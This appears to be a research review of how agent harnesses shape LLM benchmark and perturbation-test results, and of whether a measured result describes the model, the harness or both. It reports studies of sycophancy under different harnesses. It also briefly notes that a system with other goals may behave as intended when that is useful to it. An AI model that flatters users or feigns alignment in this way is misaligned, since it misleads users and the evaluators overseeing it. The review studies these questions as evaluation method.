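*How good is your harness?* statistically separates the effect of the harness from that of the model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks. Picking the best harness improved scores about as much as picking the best model, and some harnesses worked better with some models than with others. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the same model scored between 33.3% and 60.7% on a selection of Terminal-Bench tasks, depending on which of five ready-made coding harnesses it ran in.

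In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim, that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model when the models have similar ability. They tested this by running three models in three harnesses, twice per combination, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software projects. The minimal harness did not compress old context, retry failed tool calls or check the model's work. The improved harness compressed context and retried failed calls. The full harness also checked each step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier saved state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

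| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 |

Across these nine averages, the harness accounts for about 88% of the variance, the model for 3%, and their interaction and leftover noise for the other 9%. Zhang and colleagues instead compare two average variances. The variance across harnesses, calculated for each model and then averaged, is 7.8 times the variance across models, calculated for each harness and then averaged.

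Each of the three models came first in one harness. There are nine ways to compare two of the models across two of the harnesses, and the models' order reversed in six of them. Six is the maximum possible with three harnesses, because any two models must come in the same order in at least two of them. But some margins are tiny. Kimi led GPT-5.4 in the improved harness by one success in 200 attempts, and without that lead two of the six reversals would disappear.

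The design also favoured a large harness share, because Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a public leaderboard and built harnesses that differed in ways they expected to matter. They do not present the ratio as universal, and limit their thesis to long tasks and comparable models. Within those limits, a 10-point difference between the minimal and full harnesses is still large.

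They also cite public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that harness. These comparisons are observational, because different teams built the harnesses and many things changed at once.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated office work, such as reconciling records and preparing reports. Its first version covered 106 tasks, eight models and six harnesses, with 5,194 recorded runs, according to cobusgreyling's *Agent = Model + Harness*. *What Does a Harness Buy?* gives the spread between those six harnesses as 23.8 points. The revised version has 300 tasks, ten models and seven harnesses, and the harnesses' pooled averages range from 59.7 to 66.3, a spread of 6.6 points. The tasks, models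 and harnesses changed between versions, so the smaller spread doesn't show that harnesses have become more alike.

In the revised version, the gap between a model's best and worst harness on general tasks was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. Six of the seven harnesses were the best for at least one model. Stronger models tended to be less sensitive to the harness, although this depended on the measure. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, and its scores were fairly steady across harnesses, but the share of tasks it fully completed varied by 9 points.

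The published averages also show how much the shares depend on which models a study includes. Two of the ten models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, are smaller ones that Yao and colleagues ran locally, and both scored well below the rest.

| Models included | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| The eight that were not run locally | 31% | 28% | 41% |

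Without the two weak models, the harness's share of the variation is almost as large as the model's. Each combination attempted each task only once, so the last column combines any real interaction with noise.

Comparing a wide range of models makes the harness's share of the variation smaller. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared models and harnesses across many benchmarks, adjusting statistically for each benchmark's difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated effects of the models spanned 0.451 and those of four harnesses spanned 0.087, about a fifth as much. Adding one very weak model to such a comparison can widen the span for models without any change to the harnesses.

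### Studies that find small average effects

Arjmandi compared model developers' own coding harnesses with deepagents, a vendor-neutral harness, on 80 private tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's solve rate was 1.25 percentage points lower in Anthropic's harness than in deepagents, and GPT-5.5's was 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the 95% interval for Claude runs from -10.0 to +7.5 points, so a fairly large effect in either direction is still possible.

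Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The harnesses had nearly the same system prompt, which removed one likely source of variation. With the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. The number of tokens per solved task differed far more. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, it was about 28,000 in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many. Vats and Golev acknowledge that part of this gap may come from the harnesses counting tokens differently.

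Harnesses with similar pass rates also failed in different ways. OpenHands-SDK, the third harness, finished with a plausible but wrong solution in 6 of 50 runs with one model and 8 of 50 with the other, while Goose and OpenCode never did. OpenCode ran out of time slightly more often than Goose with both models (5 runs to 3 with Qwen 3.6 Plus, and 10 to 7 with MiniMax M2.5). In a perturbation test, an observer might take a tendency to settle for wrong answers as a trait of the model, but here it appeared with only one of the three harnesses.

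*What Does a Harness Buy?* tested whether swapping the harness changes results more than chance does by comparing swaps with reruns of the same harness. Seven models attempted tasks from SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool runs commands. Swapping the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models.

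*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that, across 642 coding tasks, three models and three harnesses, the task explained 32% of the variance in individual outcomes (solved or failed), the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. These figures are not comparable with the 88% from the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which is a share of the variance in averages over many tasks.

Suppose an agent solves 45% of tasks in one harness and 55% in another. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of the individual outcomes is 0.25. Each harness's success rate is 0.05 from the overall mean, so the harness contributes $0.05^2=0.0025$, or 1% of the variance, even though most developers would consider a 10-point difference large. If the analysis used only the two averages, the same difference would explain all of the variance.

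The same applies to the largest of these studies, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). It analysed 60,112 scored answers from six models on four safety benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and in three harnesses. One let the model reason in steps with simple tools, and another used a second call to criticize the first answer. The third, map-reduce, split the question into sub-questions for separate calls and combined their answers.

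The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance and the harness 0.5%. This gap is mostly due to some benchmarks being much harder than others. The model explained only 1.5%, and the main effects and two-way interactions together left 77.6% unexplained. Despite the harness's small share, map-reduce noticeably lowered the average rate of safe answers, by 7.3 points, while the other two harnesses lowered it by 0.8 points each.

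### Opposite effects that cancel out

Arjmandi's difference of -1.25 points for Claude combines two much larger ones. On 61 repairs to existing software, Anthropic's harness did 9.0 points worse than deepagents. On 19 problems from programming contests, it did 23.7 points better. Weighted by the number of tasks, these give

$$\tfrac{61}{80}(-9.0)+\tfrac{19}{80}(23.7)\approx-1.25.$$

With a different mix of tasks, the average could have favoured either harness. A test that shuffled the labels of the two kinds of task gave a p-value of 0.003, which is fairly strong evidence that the effect depended on the kind of task. But Arjmandi chose this way of splitting the tasks after seeing the data, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern, but it solved all the contest problems in both harnesses, so it could hardly have shown one on those problems.

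Gringras found that the same harness can affect models in opposite ways. On 500 questions designed to tempt a model into agreeing with the user, switching from direct answering to map-reduce changed the average rate of non-sycophantic answers across five models by only 0.4 points. But Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, a difference of 35.6 points between the two changes. Opus was the least sycophantic model when it answered directly, but ranked third with map-reduce, behind GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2.

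Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring something other than success, since sycophancy is a behavioral tendency. Opus resisted pressure better than Llama by 38 points when the models answered directly, but the two differed by only 2.4 points under map-reduce. A researcher who tested only direct answers would conclude that Opus is far more resistant, while one who tested only map-reduce might conclude that the models hardly differ.

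The reason for the split is uncertain. In an exploratory analysis, Gringras checked whether the sub-questions that a model wrote repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus's did so for about half of the questions and Llama's for about a quarter. Opus gave a non-sycophantic answer 18.7% of the time when its sub-questions repeated these details and 46.0% of the time when they did not. Llama showed a similar gap. Opus may have carried more of the pressure into its sub-questions, but the comparison does not prove this because the two groups contained different questions.

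*What Does a Harness Buy?* reports a similar case in coding. OpenCode trailed both other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. At least part of the deficit with Qwen seems to have occurred because some of the model's replies reached the output length limit and OpenCode did not ask it to continue.

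### Length, lost information and unequal harnesses

Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the shares describe different things and the samples include different models. The rest seems to depend on the tasks and the harnesses.

Long tasks give a harness more chances to affect the outcome. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent on a long run has to keep relevant information in view and learn promptly when something has gone wrong, and that the harness controls both. An agent answering a single question has little chance to lose track of information or learn of an error too late, which is consistent with the small average effects Gringras found for the two harnesses that left the question intact.

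Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because two comparisons on SWE-bench Verified gave different results. Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness scored 10 points below their full one, while mini-SWE-agent, which also lacks context management, scored almost the same as Claude Code. The studies used different models and tasks, and Zhang and colleagues allowed only 50 steps, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. A minimal harness may still be good enough if the model can do everything necessary by running commands.

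It matters more whether the agent can recover information that the harness drops. A coding agent that loses the contents of a file can usually open it again, much as GPT-6 Luna looked up facts that truncation had removed. But recovery takes time and space in the context window, which may be why the harness Lewis tested helped so much when the context window was small and the time limit was short.

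Most of the benchmark questions were multiple-choice, but in Gringras's map-reduce harness, the calls that answered the sub-questions almost never saw the options and couldn't recover them. Gringras restored the options on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. The table gives the number of safe answers.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
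| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of Opus's loss and 40% of GPT-5.2's, but none of Llama's. The new prompts also told the models to consider the options, so restoring them may not account for all of the improvement. Still, much of the apparent change in safety probably occurred because the models were missing part of the question.

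Large harness effects tend to come from comparisons that include a weak harness or a model poorly matched to its harness, such as Qwen in Goose. *What Does a Harness Buy?* mentions an extreme case from Zheng and colleagues, in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Buchanan and colleagues traced most of the gap between Codex and Terminus-2 to the time limit. Average differences are usually smaller between mature harnesses with adequate time and memory.

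*From Question Answering to Task Completion* reasonably concludes that the harness affects scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but can't explain them alone. Gaps between harnesses are well above the standard errors of most entries, but the tasks still need a model that can plan, write code and debug.

### What this suggests for perturbed games

These findings come from coding, office work and question answering, so applying them to perturbation tests is an inference. But a perturbed game usually meets several of the conditions under which harness effects were large.

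| Condition | Does a perturbed game usually meet it? |
|---|---|
| The task takes many steps | Yes, in games such as Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3; less so in a small maze |
| The agent can't recover lost information | Often, if the game announces a change once; less so if the agent can test the new rule cheaply |
| The harnesses differ widely | Yes, between research teams: some supply only screenshots, others maps, planners or long-term notes |
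| The models are of similar ability | Often, when researchers compare leading models |
| Averages hide opposite effects | Probably, when researchers pool different models or different kinds of change |

Harness effects in perturbed games are therefore likely to be closer to the large estimates than to the small ones. The main exception is a short game that shows the agent everything on each turn, like the grid mazes GPT-OSS-20B played. In such a game, changing the harness might make little difference unless the prompt changed.

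Limited evidence from ordinary games supports the same conclusion. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* found that memory helped most in longer games and perception aids helped most in spatial ones, so the effect of a harness depends on the game. On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness changed whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 ranked higher.

*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) had models play board games against the same set of opponents. DeepSeek's V4 Flash outscored Qwen3.8-Flash by 58.3% to 33.3% in the OpenCode harness. In Qwen Code, DeepSeek's score was unchanged and Qwen's rose to 63.9%. Qwen gained 30.6 points more from the switch than DeepSeek, but the interval runs from -5.6 to 69.4, so the reversal could be due to chance. In a separate set of matches, a larger Qwen model gained 50 points more from Qwen Code than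 the smaller one in Splendor, but 8.3 points less in 7 Wonders.

A harness can change the result of a perturbation test even if it has no effect on the average success rate. Suppose an agent reaches the exit in 80% of normal runs and 60% of changed runs with one harness, and in 70% of both with another. Both harnesses average 70%, so the harness has no main effect. But the perturbation effect $D$ is 20 points with the first harness and zero with the second. An experimenter using the first would report that the change disrupted the agent, and one using the second would report that it made no difference, even though both tested the same model in the same two versions of the game.

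## Whether the result describes the model, the harness or both

If the same change to a game lowers an agent's score by 20 points in one harness and not at all in another, it isn't obvious whether to attribute the drop to the model, the harness or both. Researchers have given four answers to this kind of question, mostly in debates about benchmark scores. The first attributes a result to the model as it performs in a plain harness, and the second to the model as it performs in its developer's own harness. The third attributes the result to the model and harness as one system, and the fourth attributes to the model only what stays the same across harnesses.

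### The model in a plain harness

*ARC-AGI-3* argues for testing models with as little help as possible. ARC Prize wants its official scores to show the public how close AI is to human-level general intelligence, meaning the ability to handle problems for which nobody specifically designed or trained the system. Developers can raise scores in two ways without improving that ability. They can build a harness or train a model with knowledge of the particular games in the test, or they can prepare for this type of game in general, for example by training on many artificial lookalikes. In both cases, part of the score reflects the intelligence of the people who did the preparation. ARC Prize compares its preferred test to a person entering the testing centre for the first time, with no briefing or tools.

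The same reasoning applies to perturbation tests. If a developer adds "check whether the doors still work the same way" to the prompt, the agent will probably cope better when the test replaces a door's key with a lever, but the developer, not the model, anticipated the change.

Even the plainest test has a harness, however. The official *ARC-AGI-3* runs included a system prompt with an objective ("Your goal is to win") and carried each reply forward to the next turn, although the paper describes the official scores as using no harness. It is also hard to tell where the model ends, because it may use tools behind its API, the interface through which the developer serves it, where outsiders can't see them. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harness research to end up behind the API too. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by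 step. This began as outside software around GPT-3 and became part of OpenAI's o1 a few years later.

### The model with the memory it was trained to use

ARC Prize's testing policy is meant to give people and AI systems the same procedure. But a person on level 5 remembers the reasoning behind their moves on level 2, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning removes information that every human tester had.

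OpenAI objects to the plain harness because of how it trains its models. OpenAI says that training keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation and summarizes conversations that grow too long, as ChatGPT and Codex also do. A harness that drops the reasoning therefore puts the model in conditions it wasn't trained for. In a perturbation test, the model then faces two changes at once, the new lever and the loss of its usual memory. Running the unchanged game in the same harness doesn't fully correct for this, because losing memory does more harm when there is a new rule to remember.

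François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, partly agreed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general-purpose settings that were available to all API users and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He also accepted that providers might then use different settings, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The Decoder interprets this as conceding that the official score put OpenAI at a disadvantage, but the quoted words don't go that far. The Decoder also mentions a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it had, using the same harness for every model did not treat them equally.

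Chollet's rule depends on why someone built a feature, so it allows retained reasoning but excludes a map tool written for one game. That is sensible for a contest but doesn't help much with perturbation tests, because a general-purpose summary can omit the lever announcement just as easily as a custom-made one.

ARC Prize eventually decided to publish both scores. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize explains that the Standard score compares models through one plain interface, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The Provider Adapter score shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. These labels help only if people pay attention to them, and TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol without mentioning that the harnesses differed. The Decoder similarly reported that Sol's 38.3% beat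 Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, although Sol's figure came from the public games and Opus 5's appears to be an official score from the semi-private ones.

### The model and harness as one system

ARC Prize describes the results from a third setup differently, as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because Astra could write and run code and the human testers had no such tools. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols.

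Zhang and colleagues apply this description to every harness. They treat an agent as a control loop in which the harness determines what input the model receives, what information is kept between steps and whether the model gets feedback on its errors. They conclude that coherence and error recovery over a long run are properties of the harness. People read a benchmark score as a fact about the model, about progress in the field, or about the agent as a whole, but Zhang and colleagues consider only the last reading well defined.

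Recovery depends on the model as well as the harness, so they overstate the harness's role when they argue that no property of the model can prevent relevant information from dropping out of context. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model chooses what to write in its notes, and Astra scored far higher there than Sol. Gemini 3 Pro also abandoned the false assumption about the pits in Pokémon Crystal much sooner than Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the same harness.

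Zhang and colleagues argue that anyone who compares models has to isolate the model's contribution from the harness's. One objection is that this separation is a category error, since only the combination ever acts. They accept that as a description of deployed agents, but not as a reason to stop comparing models. Their main demand is a "harness card" that discloses everything from tools and memory to permissions. They also point out that a ranking from one fixed harness holds only for that harness.

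When a test measures an agent's goals, it is safe to say that the result describes the model and harness together, but the result then applies only to that combination. An agent whose memory no longer contains the lever announcement does keep going for the key, and anyone who uses that agent will see it do so. If the developer changes the memory setting, the result no longer describes the agent in use.

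### What stays the same across harnesses

A goal might instead be a disposition of the model, meaning a tendency that appears in suitable conditions. Salt is soluble in water even while it sits in a dry jar. Similarly, a model may be disposed to seek the exit even when the harness hides the route to it.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) come close to this view in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They suggest that a "true" goal might predict behaviour across changed environments, while a spurious one predicts it only in a particular environment, perhaps because it coincides with the true goal there. They leave the idea to future work and do not discuss harnesses, but it extends to harnesses fairly naturally because a new harness also changes what the model encounters.

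The explanation should stay constant, but the behaviour may vary a great deal. In the lever game, a model that wants the exit seeks the key 10% of the time when the announcement is in view and 85% of the time when it is not. Wanting the exit explains this difference very well, but an experimenter who counted only unvarying behaviour as evidence of a goal would never conclude that the model wants the exit.

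This approach has difficulties. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability, and that a system with other goals may behave as intended when that is useful to it. Both problems can persist across many harnesses. The experimenter may also introduce some of the behavior that appears constant. If every harness tells the agent to "reach the exit", its pursuit of the exit will look like a stable trait of the model.

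### Models trained inside a harness

The disposition view assumes that an experimenter can move a model from one harness to another without changing what is under test. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, show why this is not straightforward. They used reinforcement learning to train two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on ALFWorld's household tasks. The plain harness gave a one-line description of each tool and the raw observation. A second harness added a list of the tools that would work at that moment. The richest also explained each tool in detail and showed the object the agent was carrying.

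Adding a richer harness only after training recovered little of the benefit of training with it. One version of the 7B model scored 22.5 percentage points lower when it had the rich harness only at test time than when it had also trained with it. The 3B model, trained with a different algorithm, scored 67.6% when it had the rich harness only at test time. Brief extra training in that harness raised the score to 75.9%, still 6.2 points below a model that had trained in it from the start.

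After training, Kim and colleagues also merged 13 of the tools into 5, with new names and a new calling format. The table shows the effect on one version of the 7B model. Each agent was trained and tested in the same type of harness.

| Harness | Calls in an invalid format after the change | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81.2% | 47.8 points |
| With a list of valid tools | 75.1% | 45.2 points |
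| Richest | 4.3% | 17.3 points |

The richest harness may have helped partly because its detailed descriptions were still there during the test, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. A clearer result is that training the 7B model in the plain harness with the other algorithm made it worse with the new tools. It completed 2.7% of tasks with them, down from 13.5% before this training.

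These findings give OpenAI's argument some indirect support, since they show that a mismatch between training and testing can hurt performance. But the post-hoc comparison added help the models had not had in training, whereas OpenAI objects to removing memory that its models did have. Kim and colleagues tested only small models, mostly in one environment, and measured task success. Large models trained in many harnesses may adapt more easily.

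The results also make it hard, though not impossible, to divide a score between the model and the harness, because the weights already reflect the training harness. The failed calls in Kim and colleagues' logs included `GoTo("countertop 1")`, which used a tool that did not exist but named a sensible destination. A test that recorded only the agent's final position would have missed this sign that it was still trying to get to the countertop.

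Training inside a harness could also affect a model's goals. If a model trained with a map that always marked the exit with a star, "go to the exit" and "go to the star" would earn the same reward, much as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun. Testing the model in a harness that puts the star somewhere else could show which goal it learned. This is a conjecture, and Kim and colleagues did not test anything like it.

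### Where the agent ends

Definitions of agency differ on what counts as part of an agent. The Battleship program is a useful test case because its developers wrote the objective into the planner, and the language model made only occasional adjustments.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the most permissive view. As MacDermott and colleagues summarize it, we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. On this view, we can draw the agent's boundary wherever doing so gives useful predictions. The whole Battleship program qualifies as an agent that wants to hit every ship, even though its developers supplied that goal. This description correctly predicts that the program will fire on a hospital ship, but it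 predicts very little about the language model inside.

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number. For a single decision with $n$ options, their measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_{\beta}(d\mid s)-\log\tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's actual behaviour, and $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour expected of an agent that pursues the goal $U$ with competence $\beta$. The score is the improvement in prediction over random guessing. A mouse that can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always heads for it scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

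In a two-choice version of the lever game, an agent that wants the exit but has lost the announcement chooses the key 85% of the time and scores 0.27 for wanting the key. It gets the same score for wanting to avoid the exit, because the measure treats a goal and its opposite alike. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version of the measure that would distinguish them. The calculation goes wrong because it uses the true rule, which the agent couldn't see. A better calculation would include both versions of the game and make the agent's choice depend only on what the harness displayed.

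The measure also applies to agents that follow instructions, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that the target must then include the instruction. Suppose a model is told to reach the exit in half its runs and to collect the key in the other half, and it follows the instruction 90% of the time. It scores 0 if the target is reaching the exit, but 0.37 if the target is doing whatever the prompt names.

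The experimenter sets the boundary of what this measure tests by choosing which decision to examine, such as the model's reply or the final button press. A decision always scores 0 for an outcome it cannot affect. If a planner ignored the language model completely, the shots would score highly for hitting ships and the model's replies would score 0.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents more strictly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently and they were aware of it. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A thermostat alone is not an agent either, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the paper counts the thermostat and the process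 that created it together as an agent. It applies the same reasoning to a trained policy with frozen weights, which generally counts as an agent only together with its training process.

By this reasoning, the agent in Battleship includes the developers. The planner alone would keep firing on the hospital ship, but developers who knew about the rule would have written a different objective. The case of a pathfinder with a live map is less clear, because it finds a new route when a wall moves but cannot change its destination.

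A language model has frozen weights too, but it can adapt to a new rule that appears in its context. The model and harness together pass the test if the lever announcement stays in context and the agent switches to the lever, but with the same weights they fail if truncation removes the announcement. The memory setting can therefore determine whether the system counts as an agent in this sense.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves the exit out of the lever game, their procedure may label the key as the goal, because it is the last included variable that the agent is trying to affect. The results also depend on the level of detail. In actor-critic training, one component chooses actions and another predicts the reward. A detailed analysis finds two agents with different objectives, while a coarser analysis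 finds one agent, and Kenton and colleagues accept both. But an analyst who treats the actor as mere machinery may wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence the reward. Leaving a planner out of the analysis of a game agent could cause a similar mistake.

Bellot and colleagues are more concerned with what an observer can predict than with where the agent ends. They assume that the observer knows what the agent is maximizing, and that the agent acts optimally on an internal model that is accurate in its usual environment. Their theorem gives the conditions under which past behaviour is enough to rule out one of the agent's options after a change. In a simple case with two options, let $p$ be how often the condition that the change imposes already occurred, whichever option the agent took. Let $s$ and $s^*$ be the success rates of the better and worse options under that condition.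 If the agent has no other information about its situation, the observer can rule out the worse option only if

$$p\,(1+s-s^*)>1.$$

With success rates of 90% and 10%, the condition must already have held in more than 56% of cases. Even with rates of 100% and 0%, it must have held in more than half. A perturbation test usually imposes something rare or entirely new, so earlier behaviour alone may not rule anything out. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal has even less information. The theorem applies equally to a model and to a whole system, because it doesn't depend on what is inside them. If a planner is written in code, however, the observer can read its objective and rules instead of inferring them from behaviour.

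### Which answer fits which question

The four answers compete less than they seem to, because people want different things from a test.

| Question | What to treat as the agent | Which harness to use | What to do about a planner with the goal written in |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will this product do after a change? | The whole system | The one that users will get | Keep it, because its goal is part of the product |
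| How do two models compare? | Each model in a stated harness | The same plain one, or each developer's own | Leave it out, because it can hide differences between the models |
| What did training put into the weights? | The model | Several, including one close to the training harness | Remove it, or analyse only the choices the model made |

Someone deploying the Battleship program needs to know that it will fire on the hospital ship, and it hardly matters to them whether the objective came from the model or the developers. The 20-point drop applies to a product that uses the same harness, but it may no longer apply once the developer updates the memory, tools or prompt.

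Whether to compare models in a plain harness or in their developers' own depends on the purpose of the comparison. A customer choosing between two models will probably run them with the memory features their developers provide, so the Provider Adapter score is more useful. The Standard score is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how well models decide what to remember. Memory can also affect comparisons of goals, since a model that seems more attached to the key may just have kept worse notes.

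Neither the 20 points nor the zero is enough to draw a conclusion about the weights. If the drop disappears when the harness keeps the rule change in view, the cause was probably missing information. If the agent still goes for the key in harnesses that show it the new rule and let it reach the lever, and no prompt favours the key, a disposition of the model becomes a much better explanation. One of those harnesses should resemble the one used in training, because some of Kim and colleagues' models did far worse when both the tools and the format for calling them changed. Outsiders seldom know exactly how a commercial model was trained, so the developer's own harness is usually the best guess.

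## Experiments that separate model from harness

To measure how much of a perturbation effect depends on the harness, an experimenter has to run the same model on the same two versions of a game in at least two harnesses.

### A crossed design

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model responds when a door opens with a lever instead of a key. Each run starts with a few ordinary levels in which the key opens the door. An announcement at the start of the test level then gives the new rule in the changed version and confirms the old one in the unchanged version. The door is far enough away that an agent with a short memory will no longer have the announcement in memory when it gets there.

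Harnesses A and B are identical except that A uses rolling truncation and B keeps the full history. Each of the 50 levels is played twice in every combination of harness and version, which gives 100 runs per combination and 400 in all. The researcher should mix the order of the runs, because a provider may change a model without notice. Lencevicius lists this risk as a weakness of the ARC-AGI-3 memory experiment, in which the configurations ran on different days and the model had no dated version.

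In this invented example, the success rates are as follows.

| Harness | Key still works | Lever replaces key | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (truncation) | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| B (full history) | 92% | 85% | 7 points |

The interaction contrast is the difference between the two perturbation effects:

$$I=D(M,A)-D(M,B)=(90-40)-(92-85)=43.$$

Of the 50 points lost in harness A, 43 depend on the harness. The other 7 may not all come from the model, because harness B may have its own faults, and a third harness might remove the drop or double it.

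Comparing effects in percentage points can mislead when some success rates are close to 0% or 100%, so it helps to compare the odds as well. The change divides the odds of success by 13.5 in harness A and by 2.0 in harness B, so the size of its effect depends on the harness whether it is measured in percentage points or odds.

Adding a second model shows whether the first one is unusually sensitive to the harness.

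| Model | Drop in harness A | Drop in harness B | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 points | 7 points | 43 points |
| Model 2 | 10 points | 7 points | 3 points |

The two contrasts differ by 40 points, perhaps because model 2 copies the announcement into its replies before it disappears.

Experimenters should design the change to the game as carefully as the harness. In *CRAFT* (2026), a study of robot agents, some old and new rules permitted the same action, so success after a rule change did not prove that an agent had learned the new rule. The old action should therefore fail in the changed version. For example, if a key solves the original game, it should be useless in the changed one.

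A well-chosen intervention can also reveal more than observation alone. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), language models tried to reconstruct hidden game-playing programs from their behaviour. Designing opponents to provoke informative moves improved the reconstruction in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game. The gains were mostly small and concentrated in the stronger models.

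### Sorting the failures

At a success rate of 40%, 60 of 100 runs fail, and those failures could have quite different causes. Two invented versions of the result in harness A illustrate this.

| Outcome after the change | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 40 | 40 |
| Pursuit of the old goal | 48 | 6 |
| Aimless play | 5 | 44 |
| Early stop | 7 | 10 |

Version 1 suggests that the agent is still pursuing the key or still treats it as the way to open the door. In version 2, the agent mostly seems lost. The perturbation effect and the interaction contrast are the same in both versions, so neither measure can show what the agent was pursuing.

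The researcher should write the rules for classifying runs before looking at them. A run could count as pursuit of the old goal if the agent fetches the key and takes it to the door. It could count as aimless if the agent approaches the key and the lever no more efficiently than a player that moves at random. An early stop is a run that ends before the agent has shown either pattern, whether it gave up or reached a limit. Some runs will fit none of these descriptions and should go in a separate category.

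Two people should sort the runs independently, without knowing which harness produced each one. They should see only a record of positions and actions, because the prompts would reveal the harness.

"Pursuit of the old goal" only describes behaviour, so it helps to record separately whether the agent used the new information. *EvoArena* (2026) does something similar for agents whose tasks change over time, by checking whether the changed requirement reappears in the agent's later reasoning or commands. An agent that mentions the lever but still fetches the key is much more interesting than one that never mentions the lever again.

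### Controls

Each control tests a different explanation for a drop in success or a trip to the key.

| Control | In the lever game | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A change that preserves difficulty | Mirror the level, or rename the key and lever | Any unfamiliar detail upsets the agent |
| Restating the changed rule | Repeat the new rule when the agent must choose | The agent lost the information |
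| Withholding the changed rule | Make the change without announcing it | The agent finds the lever by luck or from other clues |
| A random or scripted player | Let simple programs play in the same harness | The harness or the level produces the result by itself |
| Removing one component at a time | Switch off only the map, then only the notes | Some other part of the harness is responsible |
| Equal budgets | Use the same limits on steps, tokens and time | One harness had more opportunity to succeed |

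Arghal and colleagues mirrored and rotated their mazes for this purpose, but a change that preserves the difficulty for a search program may not preserve it for a language model. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, rewrote tic-tac-toe as a game about numbers. Players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. In a version that was harder to recognize, every number was 5 higher and the winning total was 30.

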